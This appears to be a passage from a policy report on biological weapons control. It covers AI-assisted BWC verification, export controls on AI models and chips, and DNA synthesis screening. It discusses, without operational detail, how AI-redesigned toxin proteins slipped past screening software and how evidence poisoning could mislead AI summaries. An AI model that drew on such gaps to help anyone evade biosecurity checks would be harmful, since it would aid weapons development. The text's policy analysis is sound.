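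Little seems to have followed from Trump's proposal. The United States submitted no working paper on the idea to the BWC talks that December. CBW Events reported that the only working paper at the start of the August 2026 session came from Iran and dealt with attacks on medical and biological facilities. Russia had called the proposal "brilliant", but no country appears to have announced that it was joining. By late 2026 there was no public sign of a design, a budget or a pilot.

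### How such a system could work

An AI system based on suggestions from officials and researchers might gather information about each country, compare the sources and pass anything odd to a human analyst. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, a university journal, this kind of off-site analysis is one of AI's most immediate uses in verification because nobody has to enter a laboratory.

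The yearly reports that members send to the BWC's office are the natural place to start. Software could translate them, put the details into one searchable table and compare each report with the previous year's, as it could with the declarations that the OPCW receives. If a high-security laboratory disappeared from a country's report, it might have closed, an official might have forgotten to include it, or the government might be hiding it.

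The system could next compare the reports with research papers, patents and trade data. For example, a government might declare no military research on dangerous viruses while scientists at one of its military institutes publish papers on such research. Or a small vaccine laboratory might import enough equipment for a factory. AI is well suited to this work because the relevant papers and records are scattered among millions of irrelevant ones.

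Software could check satellite images of thousands of sites every week for new buildings, fences or unusual traffic. However, most of what matters in biology happens indoors. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can look the same from above, and a small laboratory can fit inside an ordinary office block.

Software could also search genetic sequences for signs of engineering, such as a gene from an unrelated species or fragments of the standard DNA carriers that laboratories use. These signs would show that somebody had altered an organism, but scientists routinely do this for good reasons. A secret weapons programme would probably not publish its sequences, so this method would be most useful after a suspicious outbreak, when investigators had a sample to examine.

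### The uses that SIPRI finds realistic

In *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) expect AI to be most useful at first for paperwork. Of the BWC's 189 members, only 60 submitted an annual report every year from 2020 to mid-2025. Another 76 did so in some years, and 53 submitted none, including 35 that have never submitted one since the practice began in 1987. The main reasons for missed reports seem to be staff shortages and turnover, more than political resistance.

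AI could help most before a country submits its BWC report. A ministry could use it to collect information from other ministries, draft the report and check it against earlier ones, though officials would still need to review the result and take responsibility for it. As of March 2026, nobody had used AI for these reports. More complete reports would build some confidence by themselves, and any later system for comparing countries would need them.

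SIPRI's researchers also see a use for AI inside laboratories, many of which now keep digital records of who enters, how much material staff use and when they take samples out of storage. Software could flag a sample that staff withdrew more often than their approved project required. Drug manufacturers already use similar tools to spot production faults. National inspectors visit only occasionally, so these flags could help them choose which records to examine. But the records would stay with the laboratory and its own government, so they would do little to reassure countries that suspect that government of cheating.

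Experience with export licensing suggests that AI may not apply legal rules reliably. Smith and colleagues report that publicly available chatbots often misclassify products, even when users supply the relevant laws and control lists, because they fail to account for the many conditions and exceptions. Judging compliance with the BWC would be even harder, because it depends on the purpose of an activity rather than on whether an item appears on a list.

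The use of AI for verification has been described as "largely conceptual". Countries would first need to agree on which data to use, how to test the model and how it should explain its results. People would have to make the final judgements and record how the software influenced those judgements. Poorer countries would need access to the tools and training to use them, which they could seek under Article X of the BWC. The convention also has no body that could assess an AI finding or hear a government's challenge to it.

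### Why most alarms would be false

As with the signs of misuse on chemistry platforms, rare violations mean that even a very accurate system would mostly flag innocent sites. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it monitored 10,000 sites, of which 5 were violating the treaty. It would flag 95% of the violators and only 1% of the innocent sites. On average, the results would be:

| | Sites | Flagged | Not flagged |
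|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Innocent sites | 9,995 | 99.95 | 9,895.05 |
| Total | 10,000 | 104.70 | 9,895.30 |

The system would raise about 105 alarms, of which about 5 would be true. A flagged site would have roughly a 1 in 22 chance of being a violator, compared with 1 in 2,000 for a site chosen at random. This would help a lot in deciding where to look, since 105 sites are far easier to investigate than 10,000. But a government that treated every alarm as proof would make about 20 false accusations for each correct one. There would also be about a 23% chance that the system missed at least one of the five violators, assuming its misses were independent.

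These error rates are optimistic. Developers would need many confirmed violations to measure how many violators a system catches, but only a handful of secret state programmes are known since the BWC took effect. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites instead of 1%, it would produce about 500 false alarms alongside the same 5 true ones.

AI can flag possible violations, but people have to investigate them. In the 1990s, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had bought far more growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have needed. AI might find that kind of mismatch faster. But the inspectors also had authority from the Security Council to enter sites, question staff and demand documents. Under pressure from the inspectors, Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme.

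BWC members have no power to demand inspections, so if AI flagged suspicious activity, a government could still only request consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, as it can today. AI would also do little to overcome governments' resistance to inspections. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, governments worry that inspections could expose commercial secrets and that visitors could mistake legitimate research for weapons work. Laboratory staff can also remove evidence quickly, so even a visit might not establish whether a violation occurred.

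### Could countries trust the results?

A basic objection is that data cannot reveal intent, because the same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, notes that some experts increasingly think true verification of the BWC may be impossible for this reason. Supporters of AI can reply that the treaty's purpose test also covers types and quantities, so analysts can look for activities that don't fit a government's explanation without proving intent. That might work for large-scale production, but it would work much less well for a small research team and hardly at all for design work on a private computer, where AI helps a weapons programme most.

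The amount of available data also varies widely between countries. A democracy with many universities publishes thousands of papers that software can search for anything unusual, while a secretive government may publish almost nothing and so appear compliant. Treating missing data as suspicious would penalise countries that lack the staff to write reports. A fairer method would compare each country mainly with its own past and show how much information each result was based on. A low score based on very little data would then be treated as inconclusive rather than as evidence of compliance. The system would still have the least information about the most secretive countries.

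Somebody could also plant evidence. Dekens's *Evidence Poisoning* describes how a false claim can spread from one anonymous account to other accounts, a low-quality website and finally an AI-written summary, so that an investigator who finds five sources may have found only one. A government could use this method to frame a rival or to bury real evidence among false leads. Analysts can defend themselves by tracing each claim to its origin and treating AI summaries only as leads. SIPRI's researchers also suggest storing digital fingerprints of official documents in a shared, tamper-evident record like those used for cryptocurrencies. This would show whether anyone had altered a document since it was registered, but not whether the original was true.

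The hardest objection to answer is that states won't trust another state's model. In the same passage of his speech, Trump blamed the COVID-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", a disputed claim. China would be unlikely to accept findings from a system designed by a government that had already reached that conclusion, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept findings from a Chinese or Russian system.

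An international office could instead run a model that every member could test beforehand. Each alarm could link to the original documents, so governments could check the evidence without trusting the software. Several countries could also run their own models on the same data and compare results. But a violator could use its access to the shared model to practise avoiding detection, and the BWC's current office is far too small to run such a system. Smith and colleagues warn that, without shared standards, AI could increase disagreements about compliance.

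### A political opening

Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought Trump's speech mattered more as a political signal than as a technical plan. The United States had given vague answers to calls for binding verification for decades, and now its president had endorsed the goal. Even Russia had praised him for it. Fluegel suggested that other members use this interest to win broader American support for the treaty. For example, the United States could supply poorer countries with AI tools for medical research and for their BWC reports, which would promote American technology while meeting the demand for cooperation under Article X.

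NTI also wants technology to be part of a wider strategy that includes better yearly reports, a stronger BWC office and a regular review of new science. It also proposes an assessment process modelled on the Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts review how well a country is prepared for health emergencies. All of these measures could start before a reliable AI system exists, and they would improve the information available to such a system.

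Fluegel warned in December 2025 that the opportunity was already fading because the United States had done so little to follow up. US conduct since then supports his warning. In August 2026 the United States expressed doubts about the words "legally-binding", which are hard to reconcile with a drive to enforce the treaty.

The next opportunity may come in 2027. According to CBW Events, members clearly agree that the next Review Conference should create the further working group on verification. That group could start with a small trial in which a few governments volunteer their past reports, let software search them for inconsistencies, and explain each inconsistency it finds. The trial would give members their first real evidence of how often such software raises false alarms, though it would not catch a violator.

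## Can export controls reach AI models, software and know-how?

Export controls can legally cover AI models, software and know-how, but at present they mostly do not. Governments already require licences to send some software and know-how abroad. In January 2025 the United States extended this requirement to the most powerful AI models, but dropped the rule before companies had to comply. The Australia Group, whose control lists many countries follow, has not listed any AI model. Export controls also generally exempt published information, including the weights of any model that everyone is free to download.

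### Lists, licences and catch-all clauses

Three of the Australia Group's five lists cover ingredients for chemical weapons, organisms and toxins that harm people or animals, and organisms that attack plants. The other two cover equipment for chemical and biological work, and related software and "technology", which in export law means know-how.

A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government. Officials consider who the buyer is, whether the stated use makes sense and whether the buyer has diverted goods before. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), they should refuse if they conclude that the item is meant for a weapons programme or that the risk of diversion is significant. If one member has refused an export, another member must consult it before licensing an essentially identical one. This "no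 undercut" policy makes it harder for a buyer refused by one country to get the item from another.

Members of the Australia Group can change its lists at a meeting, or afterwards through a proposal that passes unless a member objects by a deadline (Brockmann, *The Australia Group at 40*, 2025). Each government then has to write the change into its own law, which takes time. The EU adopted an update covering the Group's 2024 decisions in September 2025 (Mondaq, *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, 2025).

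Catch-all clauses let members control items that are on no list. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the government warns that the item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter who knows that an item is intended for such weapons must tell the government, which then decides whether to require a licence. Brockmann reports that many governments prefer to rely on catch-all clauses and talks with industry rather than list an emerging technology while its technical features are still changing.

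That preference makes sense for AI. A list entry needs something an exporter can measure, such as the volume of a tank, and no agreed measurement separates dangerous models from harmless ones. But a catch-all clause works only if somebody knows or suspects what the buyer intends. The no-undercut policy also doesn't cover catch-all refusals. If France blocked the export of an unlisted model to a suspicious laboratory, the policy wouldn't require Canada to consult France before letting a Canadian company send the same laboratory a similar model.

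### Exports that cross no border post

Intangible technology transfer is the export of software or know-how without any goods, for example by email, download, remote access or teaching. The Group's lists treat sending controlled know-how by electronic media, fax or telephone as an export. They cover written material, such as plans, formulas and manuals, and "technical assistance", which includes training, consulting and spoken advice. A chemist who explains on a video call how to make a listed chemical may therefore need a licence.

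The controls on know-how have three exemptions, which appear in both equipment lists:

- **Public domain.** This means information that somebody has made available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright doesn't count as a restriction.
- **Basic scientific research.** This covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, and not aimed primarily at a specific practical goal.
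- **Patent applications.** An applicant may send the minimum information that the application requires.

Without these exemptions, a lecturer with foreign students might need a licence to teach from a textbook. But the research exemption is of limited use here, because much AI work in biology and chemistry aims at a drug or another product. The exemptions appear only in the lists, not in the catch-all clause of the Group's guidelines, so national law has to settle whether they apply to unlisted items.

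The control lists restrict software less than know-how. They cover software only where an entry specifically includes it, and they exempt public-domain software and programs that anyone can buy and install without much help.

Enforcement is difficult because exporters can send controlled files by email, which customs officers do not inspect. Governments depend mainly on exporters to classify their own files and keep records. According to Brockmann, countries also apply the rules differently when people store or share controlled files in the cloud. The Group's members discussed controls on intangible transfers at every annual meeting from 2023 to 2026, which suggests that they know this is a weak point.

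### What the Group has said about AI

The chair of the Australia Group issues a public statement after each annual meeting. The statement from the Australia Group (2023) refers to the "risks of misuse of emerging technologies" but does not mention AI. The Australia Group (2024) listed AI among the subjects members had discussed, alongside DNA synthesis and automation. The Australia Group (2025) gave AI a separate sentence, reporting that members had noted its benefits and risks. The 2026 statement repeats that sentence almost exactly.

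Japan's slightly different account of the 2026 meeting mentions discussions of the proliferation risks of emerging technologies, including AI, but leaves out their benefits (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026).

These sentences are limited evidence because large parts of the statements are standard wording that changes little from year to year, and the detailed work is confidential. The control lists are better evidence because members publish them. Neither the Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (1 October 2025) nor its *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (12 March 2026) contains an entry for AI models or design tools. Members agreed on further updates in June 2026, but the chair's statement does not mention adding AI.

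A government could try to apply the existing wording to AI models. The lists control know-how "directly associated with" listed toxins and organisms, and their examples of technical data include "models" and "formulae", though the drafters presumably meant engineering models. If a company trained an AI model solely to design variants of one listed toxin, a licensing officer might reasonably treat its weights as controlled know-how. That argument would be much weaker for a general chatbot.

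### Software, machines and data

The closest precedent for an AI listing is a control on software for machines that make DNA. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of dual-use items, proposed it in November 2020. The Australia Group agreed to it after a meeting in May 2021, and the United States put it into law that October as entry 2D352. The reason, according to the Federal Register (2021), was that someone with the software and a suitable machine could produce a dangerous organism or toxin from a digital sequence, without acquiring any controlled biological material.

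The entry covers software that is both designed for a listed DNA synthesiser and "capable of" designing and building working genetic elements from sequence data. One commenter on the proposal objected that "capable of" could catch software made for quite different purposes. BIS replied that a rule limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would be far too narrow.

An AI entry would raise a harder version of the same problem. A rule for any model "capable of" designing a toxin might cover general chatbots used by millions of people, while a rule for models designed to make weapons would cover almost nothing, because few developers would build one and none would advertise it. Entry 2D352 avoids the problem by covering only software for a particular kind of machine, so it would not normally apply to a design tool such as Evo 2, which was not built to run a synthesiser.

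The Australia Group has also kept tightening its controls on equipment. Its *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) covered DNA synthesisers only if they made strands longer than 1,500 units with an error rate below 5%. By October 2025 members had lowered the minimum length to 500 and dropped the error-rate condition.

In 2024, Australia Group members added controls on automated machines that make peptides, the short chains of amino acids from which proteins are built. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) explains that newer machines can make chains of more than 100 amino acids. Most listed protein toxins are longer, averaging about 300, but the trend towards longer chains worried members. The control covers machines above a certain production scale, so it can stop a toxin designer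 from obtaining a large synthesiser, whether or not the design came from AI. It does not restrict the design itself.

In January 2025, the United States went further on its own by tightening export controls on equipment that produces biological data. The rule covers advanced flow cytometers, which measure many properties of individual cells, and certain mass spectrometers for studying whole proteins. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called these instruments "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (2025). BIS also warned that biotechnology combined with AI and biological design tools could make it easier to design and use new weapons, according to WilmerHale's *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025).

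The rule aims to slow down a rival's AI by limiting the data it can learn from. This could matter for a state that wants to build large private datasets, but it would do little against someone who uses published data or a model others have already trained. The machines it covers also have many ordinary uses in medicine, so the rule affects far more hospitals and drug companies than weapons programmes.

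### The American rule on model weights

In the same week, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It created entry 4E091, the first US export control written for model weights. The entry covered models that had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (individual calculations) to train and whose developers had not published the weights.

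If one advanced AI chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, it would need almost 8,000 years to reach the threshold, while 100,000 such chips would need about 29 days. Only a few companies could afford computing on that scale in early 2025.

Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights almost anywhere, with an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close partners. BIS expected to refuse licences for most other recipients. It also extended the rule to some models that foreign companies trained on American chips. One reason BIS gave was that advanced models could make it easier for non-experts to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

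Training computation was a convenient threshold because developers can estimate it before they finish a model, but it is a poor measure of biological danger. Training Evo 2 took roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a fiftieth of the threshold, and the model would have been exempt anyway because its developers published the weights. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but only to decide which developers had to report to the government. BIS did not adopt that lower threshold in the export rule.

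BIS also chose not to control closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. Restricting a model would have achieved little when a better one was freely available. But anyone, in any country, who released a strong open-weight model could therefore shrink the set of models that the United States controlled.

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with countries outside the favoured group, including 17 of the EU's 27 members. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

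On the same day, BIS warned in guidance that companies might need a licence to supply chips or computing services if they knew that a customer would use them to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, on behalf of China or certain other countries. This catch-all approach depends on what the supplier knows about the customer. No general control on model weights appears to have replaced entry 4E091.

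### Chips

Weapons of mass destruction are one reason for the US controls on AI chips, but not the main one. When the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, officials mentioned these weapons alongside military modernisation and human rights abuses. Each entry on the US control list gives its reasons for control. The main entry for AI chips lists regional stability, a much broader category than chemical and biological weapons, which is the reason listed in entry 2D352.

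Chip controls also do little to limit the AI uses that matter most for these weapons. They can make it harder for a rival to train the largest general models. But training a specialised biological tool takes far less computing power, and a small group that has downloaded a finished model may need only a few chips to run it.

The policy has since become part of trade bargaining. In 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell certain advanced chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, but kept stricter rules for more powerful ones. The US government probably does not see these chips chiefly as a step towards biological weapons, since it was willing to sell access to them.

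### Three cases

An American or European company with a model that is good at biology could send the weights to a customer abroad, publish them, or keep them on its own servers and let foreign users ask the model questions.

| What the company does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sends closed weights to a foreign customer | An export, but usually without a licence unless the country is under embargo, the buyer is under sanctions or the company knows of a weapons use | An export if the customer is outside the EU, but usually without a licence unless the catch-all clause or a national list applies |
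| Publishes the same weights online | Outside the export regulations | Exempt from the EU list as public-domain information |
| Lets a foreign user ask questions | The model is not exported; an answer could be, if it contains controlled know-how that nobody has published | Broadly the same |

US and EU law both treat an electronic transfer as an export, so a company that sends closed model weights abroad is exporting them whether it ships a hard drive or shares a download link. In the United States, showing controlled know-how to a foreign engineer inside the country can also count as an export to the engineer's home country. However, no control-list entry covers the weights. EU governments could fill this gap without waiting for the Australia Group, because EU law lets a member state add items to its own national list. Other members can then require licences for the same items, as Global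 Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

**Published weights.** Under US rules, posting unclassified technology on a website that anyone can use normally takes it outside the export regulations, with exceptions for some encryption software and firearms designs. A company that publishes model weights this way doesn't need to know who downloads them. The regulations might apply if the company approved each user and forbade them to share the file, because the exclusion only covers technology that people are free to pass on.

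European law is less clear on whether publishing controlled information for the first time requires an export licence. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed one to publish a paper on a dangerous virus in an American journal. He argued that the work was basic research and that his methods were already public. A district court rejected both arguments in 2013, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The question therefore remains open for items on control lists, but it doesn't arise for most AI models because they aren't listed.

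When a chatbot answers a user in another country, the model's weights stay where they are and only text crosses the border. If the text explains something from a textbook, the public-domain exemption applies. If it contains unpublished know-how for producing a listed toxin, the company that runs the chatbot may have exported controlled technology without any employee having seen it.

Many answers fall between these two cases. A model may combine public facts in a way nobody has published, or correct a user's mistake with advice that appears in no manual. A biological design tool may return a new sequence, which cannot already be public. It is uncertain whether courts would treat such outputs as exports of controlled know-how. The basic-research exemption might protect a university scientist who asked the same question, but the company usually cannot tell what the user is working on.

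US law forbids Americans to knowingly support a chemical or biological weapons effort anywhere, even if no controlled item is involved. Because the rule requires knowledge, it would rarely cover a model's automatic reply. Officials also could not license answers one at a time, so in practice most of the screening has to come from the company's own filters and account checks.

### Open-weight models and China

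The most serious practical objection to export controls is that they leave out open-weight models, which a would-be attacker can use unmonitored. Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models, and government institutes have begun to test them. China is not in the Australia Group, so even a unanimous decision by members to require export licenses for model weights would not bind it.

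Supporters of controls can reply that delay has some value. If the best closed models are a year ahead of the best open ones, a control on closed weights gives governments and drug companies a year to prepare defences, though they gain very little if the gap is only three months. The benefit also depends on the closed model having dangerous capabilities that the open one lacks, which governments would have to test for.

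A government could close the gap at home by requiring a licence to publish powerful weights, but this would be a much larger step than controlling exports. In the United States it would probably face a constitutional challenge, because an appeals court ruled in 2000 that the Constitution's protection of free speech covers computer source code. It is hard to predict how a court would treat weights, which are billions of numbers that people cannot read as they would a program. A national rule would also not stop publishers in other countries.

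Adding China to the Group might help with AI but make the Group's other work harder. The Group works by consensus, and Brockmann credits its progress partly to its members' similar outlook. It is the only one of the four main export control groups without Russia as a member. Countries can follow the Group's rules without joining. Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro have formally promised to do so, and most countries that have set up export controls since 2004 use some version of the Group's lists. If members agreed to add an AI entry to those lists, it would therefore spread well beyond them, though probably not to every country whose companies publish models.

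### The burden on research

Export controls also take up researchers' time. Biology laboratories often have staff and partners from many countries, so even ordinary work can require a licence. When BIS proposed the control on DNA software, one respondent warned that it could damage collaboration with allies. BIS replied that exporters would generally not need a licence for destinations in the Australia Group.

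That answer works well for an American laboratory with a partner in Germany, but much less well for one with a partner in Brazil or Kenya, which are not members. The research exemption helps with know-how but not with machines, and a scientist whose project may lead to a vaccine cannot be sure that it counts as basic research. A control on model weights would create similar uncertainty for international teams that train a model together. Governments could reduce the burden with general licences that cover low-risk partners in advance, but they would first have to decide which countries count as low-risk.

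### Is it fair to the countries left out?

Many developing countries regard these controls as discriminatory. Article X of the BWC and Article XI of the CWC promise cooperation in peaceful science. During the CWC negotiations, non-aligned countries argued that Article XI would make barriers to the chemical trade unacceptable. China has revived the complaint at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted Chinese resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. No member of the Australia Group voted for any of them, though one member, India, abstained all three times. Kazakhstan voted for all three despite its promise to follow the Group's rules.

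The Group replies that the treaties also forbid helping anyone to obtain these weapons, and that a government cannot keep that promise without checking exports. Resolution 1540 strengthens this argument by requiring every country to have export controls. Under the Group's guidelines, members do not intend to impede trade that could not contribute to weapons. Brockmann also cites research suggesting that countries with good controls become more trusted partners in high-technology trade.

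These replies justify having controls, but they don't show that members apply them fairly. Members keep their discussions of refusals confidential, so a country that is refused a fermenter cannot check whether the evidence was sound or whether countries with similar records received one.

Recent American policy strengthens the critics' case. The January 2025 rule on laboratory equipment referred to countries seeking "asymmetric military advantage", and the AI Diffusion rule sorted most of the world into favoured and less favoured groups. Both rules mentioned weapons, but they also served to keep the United States ahead of its rivals. Other countries would be more likely to accept a future control on dangerous biological models if governments kept it narrow, published the reasons for it and separated it from the competition over chips.

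## Can governments control the data, DNA orders and laboratories that a weapon would need?

Governments can control some of these things, and custom-made DNA is the easiest. Someone with a design for a virus still needs its genetic material, and only a limited number of companies and machines can make that from a computer file. Ordinary chemicals are harder to control because many businesses use them. Biological data and design tools are harder still because scientists have already put much of both online.

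Controls on materials work regardless of which AI model, if any, gave the advice. A DNA supplier that checks its orders doesn't need to know whether the customer consulted a closed American model, an open-weight Chinese one or a textbook. Governments can also adopt these controls before settling whether a lack of tacit knowledge, or hands-on laboratory skill, stops most would-be attackers. If it does, the checks are a modest extra expense, but they matter more if AI is weakening that barrier.

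Controls on data, DNA orders and laboratories are mainly useful against individuals and groups, who have to buy what they need from others. They do much less against states, because a government with a weapons programme can make its own DNA, run its own laboratories and exempt both from its rules.

### How a supplier checks a DNA order

A customer uploads a DNA sequence as a string of letters, and the supplier makes the matching DNA and ships it. Synthesis screening means that the supplier checks both the sequence and the customer before shipping.

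Software does the first part. Under rules that the US government issued in 2024, it compared each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA), or the protein that the stretch encodes, with databases of known organisms, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. If the best match came from an organism or toxin on a government control list, the stretch counted as a "sequence of concern". The rules made an exception for sequences that also occur in identical form in an unregulated organism. Without it, suppliers would have had to investigate many ordinary genes that dangerous bacteria share with harmless relatives.

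A match doesn't mean the customer is dangerous, because companies that make vaccines and diagnostic tests regularly need pieces of harmful viruses. An employee therefore has to find out who is ordering the DNA and why. Under the 2024 rules, the supplier had to confirm that the customer belonged to a legitimate institution and had a real need for the DNA. It also had to check the institution's legal standing and whether the institution worked in the life sciences or another field that uses synthetic DNA.

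Vetting works best against outsiders. An insider at a respected institute would pass most of these checks, because the institute is real and the stated project may be too. A new company or community laboratory may look suspicious only because it has no track record.

Many large suppliers screen DNA orders voluntarily through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips it may win the sale. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* likewise argues that voluntary screening tends to decline because suppliers pay for it while everyone else gets most of the benefit.

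In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio sets out what success by 2030 would look like. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a particular order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would still succeed 28% of the time. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to prevent would-be attackers from telling which suppliers are careless. If suppliers report suspicious orders, each failed attempt also carries a risk of arrest.

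### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Screening DNA orders against known threats works only if a new threat resembles an old one. Commercial screening software failed to recognise some AI-redesigned versions of known dangerous proteins in a Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian, Bartling and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025). Horvitz, one of the researchers, writes in *The Paraphrase Project* that the team worked with four DNA synthesis companies on a fix. Screening companies released their fixes before the paper appeared. In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec, an engineering news site.

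The 97% is encouraging, but it comes from a computer test of predicted sequences. Nobody knows how the proteins would behave in reality, so some of the missed designs might be harmless. The test also used variations on proteins that biologists already know to be dangerous. Outside experts told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, that predicting which newly created proteins would be harmful is a significant challenge ahead. Software would have to work out what a protein does from its sequence alone, which biologists can do for only some proteins.

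The United States had planned to extend its 2024 rules, from 13 October 2026, to sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from an unregulated organism. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still had not issued the promised guidance. Without it, each supplier would have had to decide for itself what counts as dangerous.

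The software will need regular updates as design tools improve, whatever the standard. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that somebody must pay for the updates, test them and make sure suppliers install them. The 2025 repair depended on researchers choosing to look for the problem and companies choosing to fix it.

### American rules

The US government published voluntary guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which President Biden had called for in his executive order on AI. As a condition of their grants, scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic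 DNA, and machines that make it, from suppliers that screened.

The condition had barely begun to apply when President Trump, on 5 May 2025, ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They took 18 months, releasing the new policy on 5 November 2026. Its requirements take effect in stages until October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes what changed.

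| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest stretch checked | 200 nucleotides, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Who checks the supplier | The supplier vouches for itself | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) verifies screening systems and tests suppliers |
| What counts as dangerous | Best matches to regulated organisms and toxins, with a wider definition due in October 2026 | A list and algorithm that NIST maintains |
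| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers report unresolved concerns, and screening providers report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years, which would help investigators trace the source of an outbreak. A scientist who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to monitor their researchers' purchases.

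The policy is stricter than its predecessor on benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A supplier can refuse to ship DNA, but once it has sold a machine it may never see what the buyer makes. The 2024 framework asked manufacturers to build screening into their machines, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *FAQs*. The new policy requires machines to block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. But this requirement applies only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that many older ones are already in use, and the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them.

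*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, relays the reactions of Gronvall and two other specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, though he found some of its key terms vague. Gronvall warned that scientists can alter DNA in many ways that don't begin with a synthetic order. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

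The policy's biggest gap is that it covers only people and organisations that take federal research money. A private company or an amateur without that money can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. Suppliers that sell to both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, as Esvelt hopes, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to start screening.

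### Bills for everyone else

A president can attach conditions to grants, but a rule for every US DNA supplier needs a firmer legal basis. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group ARI asked Congress to give agencies clearer authority over DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines. Trump's order had also called for a legislative proposal within 180 days.

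Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in January. It would direct the Commerce Department to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, whoever the customer is. It would also set up a place at NIST to test new biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In the House, Representatives August Pfluger, a Republican, and Chrissy Houlahan, a Democrat, have a narrower bill.

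Mandatory screening of DNA orders has unusually broad support. On 3 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biologists and former officials in an open letter asking Congress to pass a law that session requiring screening and record-keeping, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that AI executives give up little by signing, because the cost falls on DNA suppliers rather than model developers. But major DNA suppliers also want a law, because it would stop competitors from saving money by not screening.

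Companies that support screening rules could also shape them to suit themselves. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists this problem, known as regulatory capture, among those to avoid. Large suppliers already have screening staff and could favour requirements that small rivals would struggle to afford. Hopkins recommends expanding the market for independent screening services, which a small supplier could hire instead of building its own system.

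Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. NTI is aiming for a combined bill early in the next Congress, with binding rules a year after it passes. California has been considering a similar law, Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack supports its aim but thinks rules that vary by state would be hard to administer.

### Britain, the European Union and China

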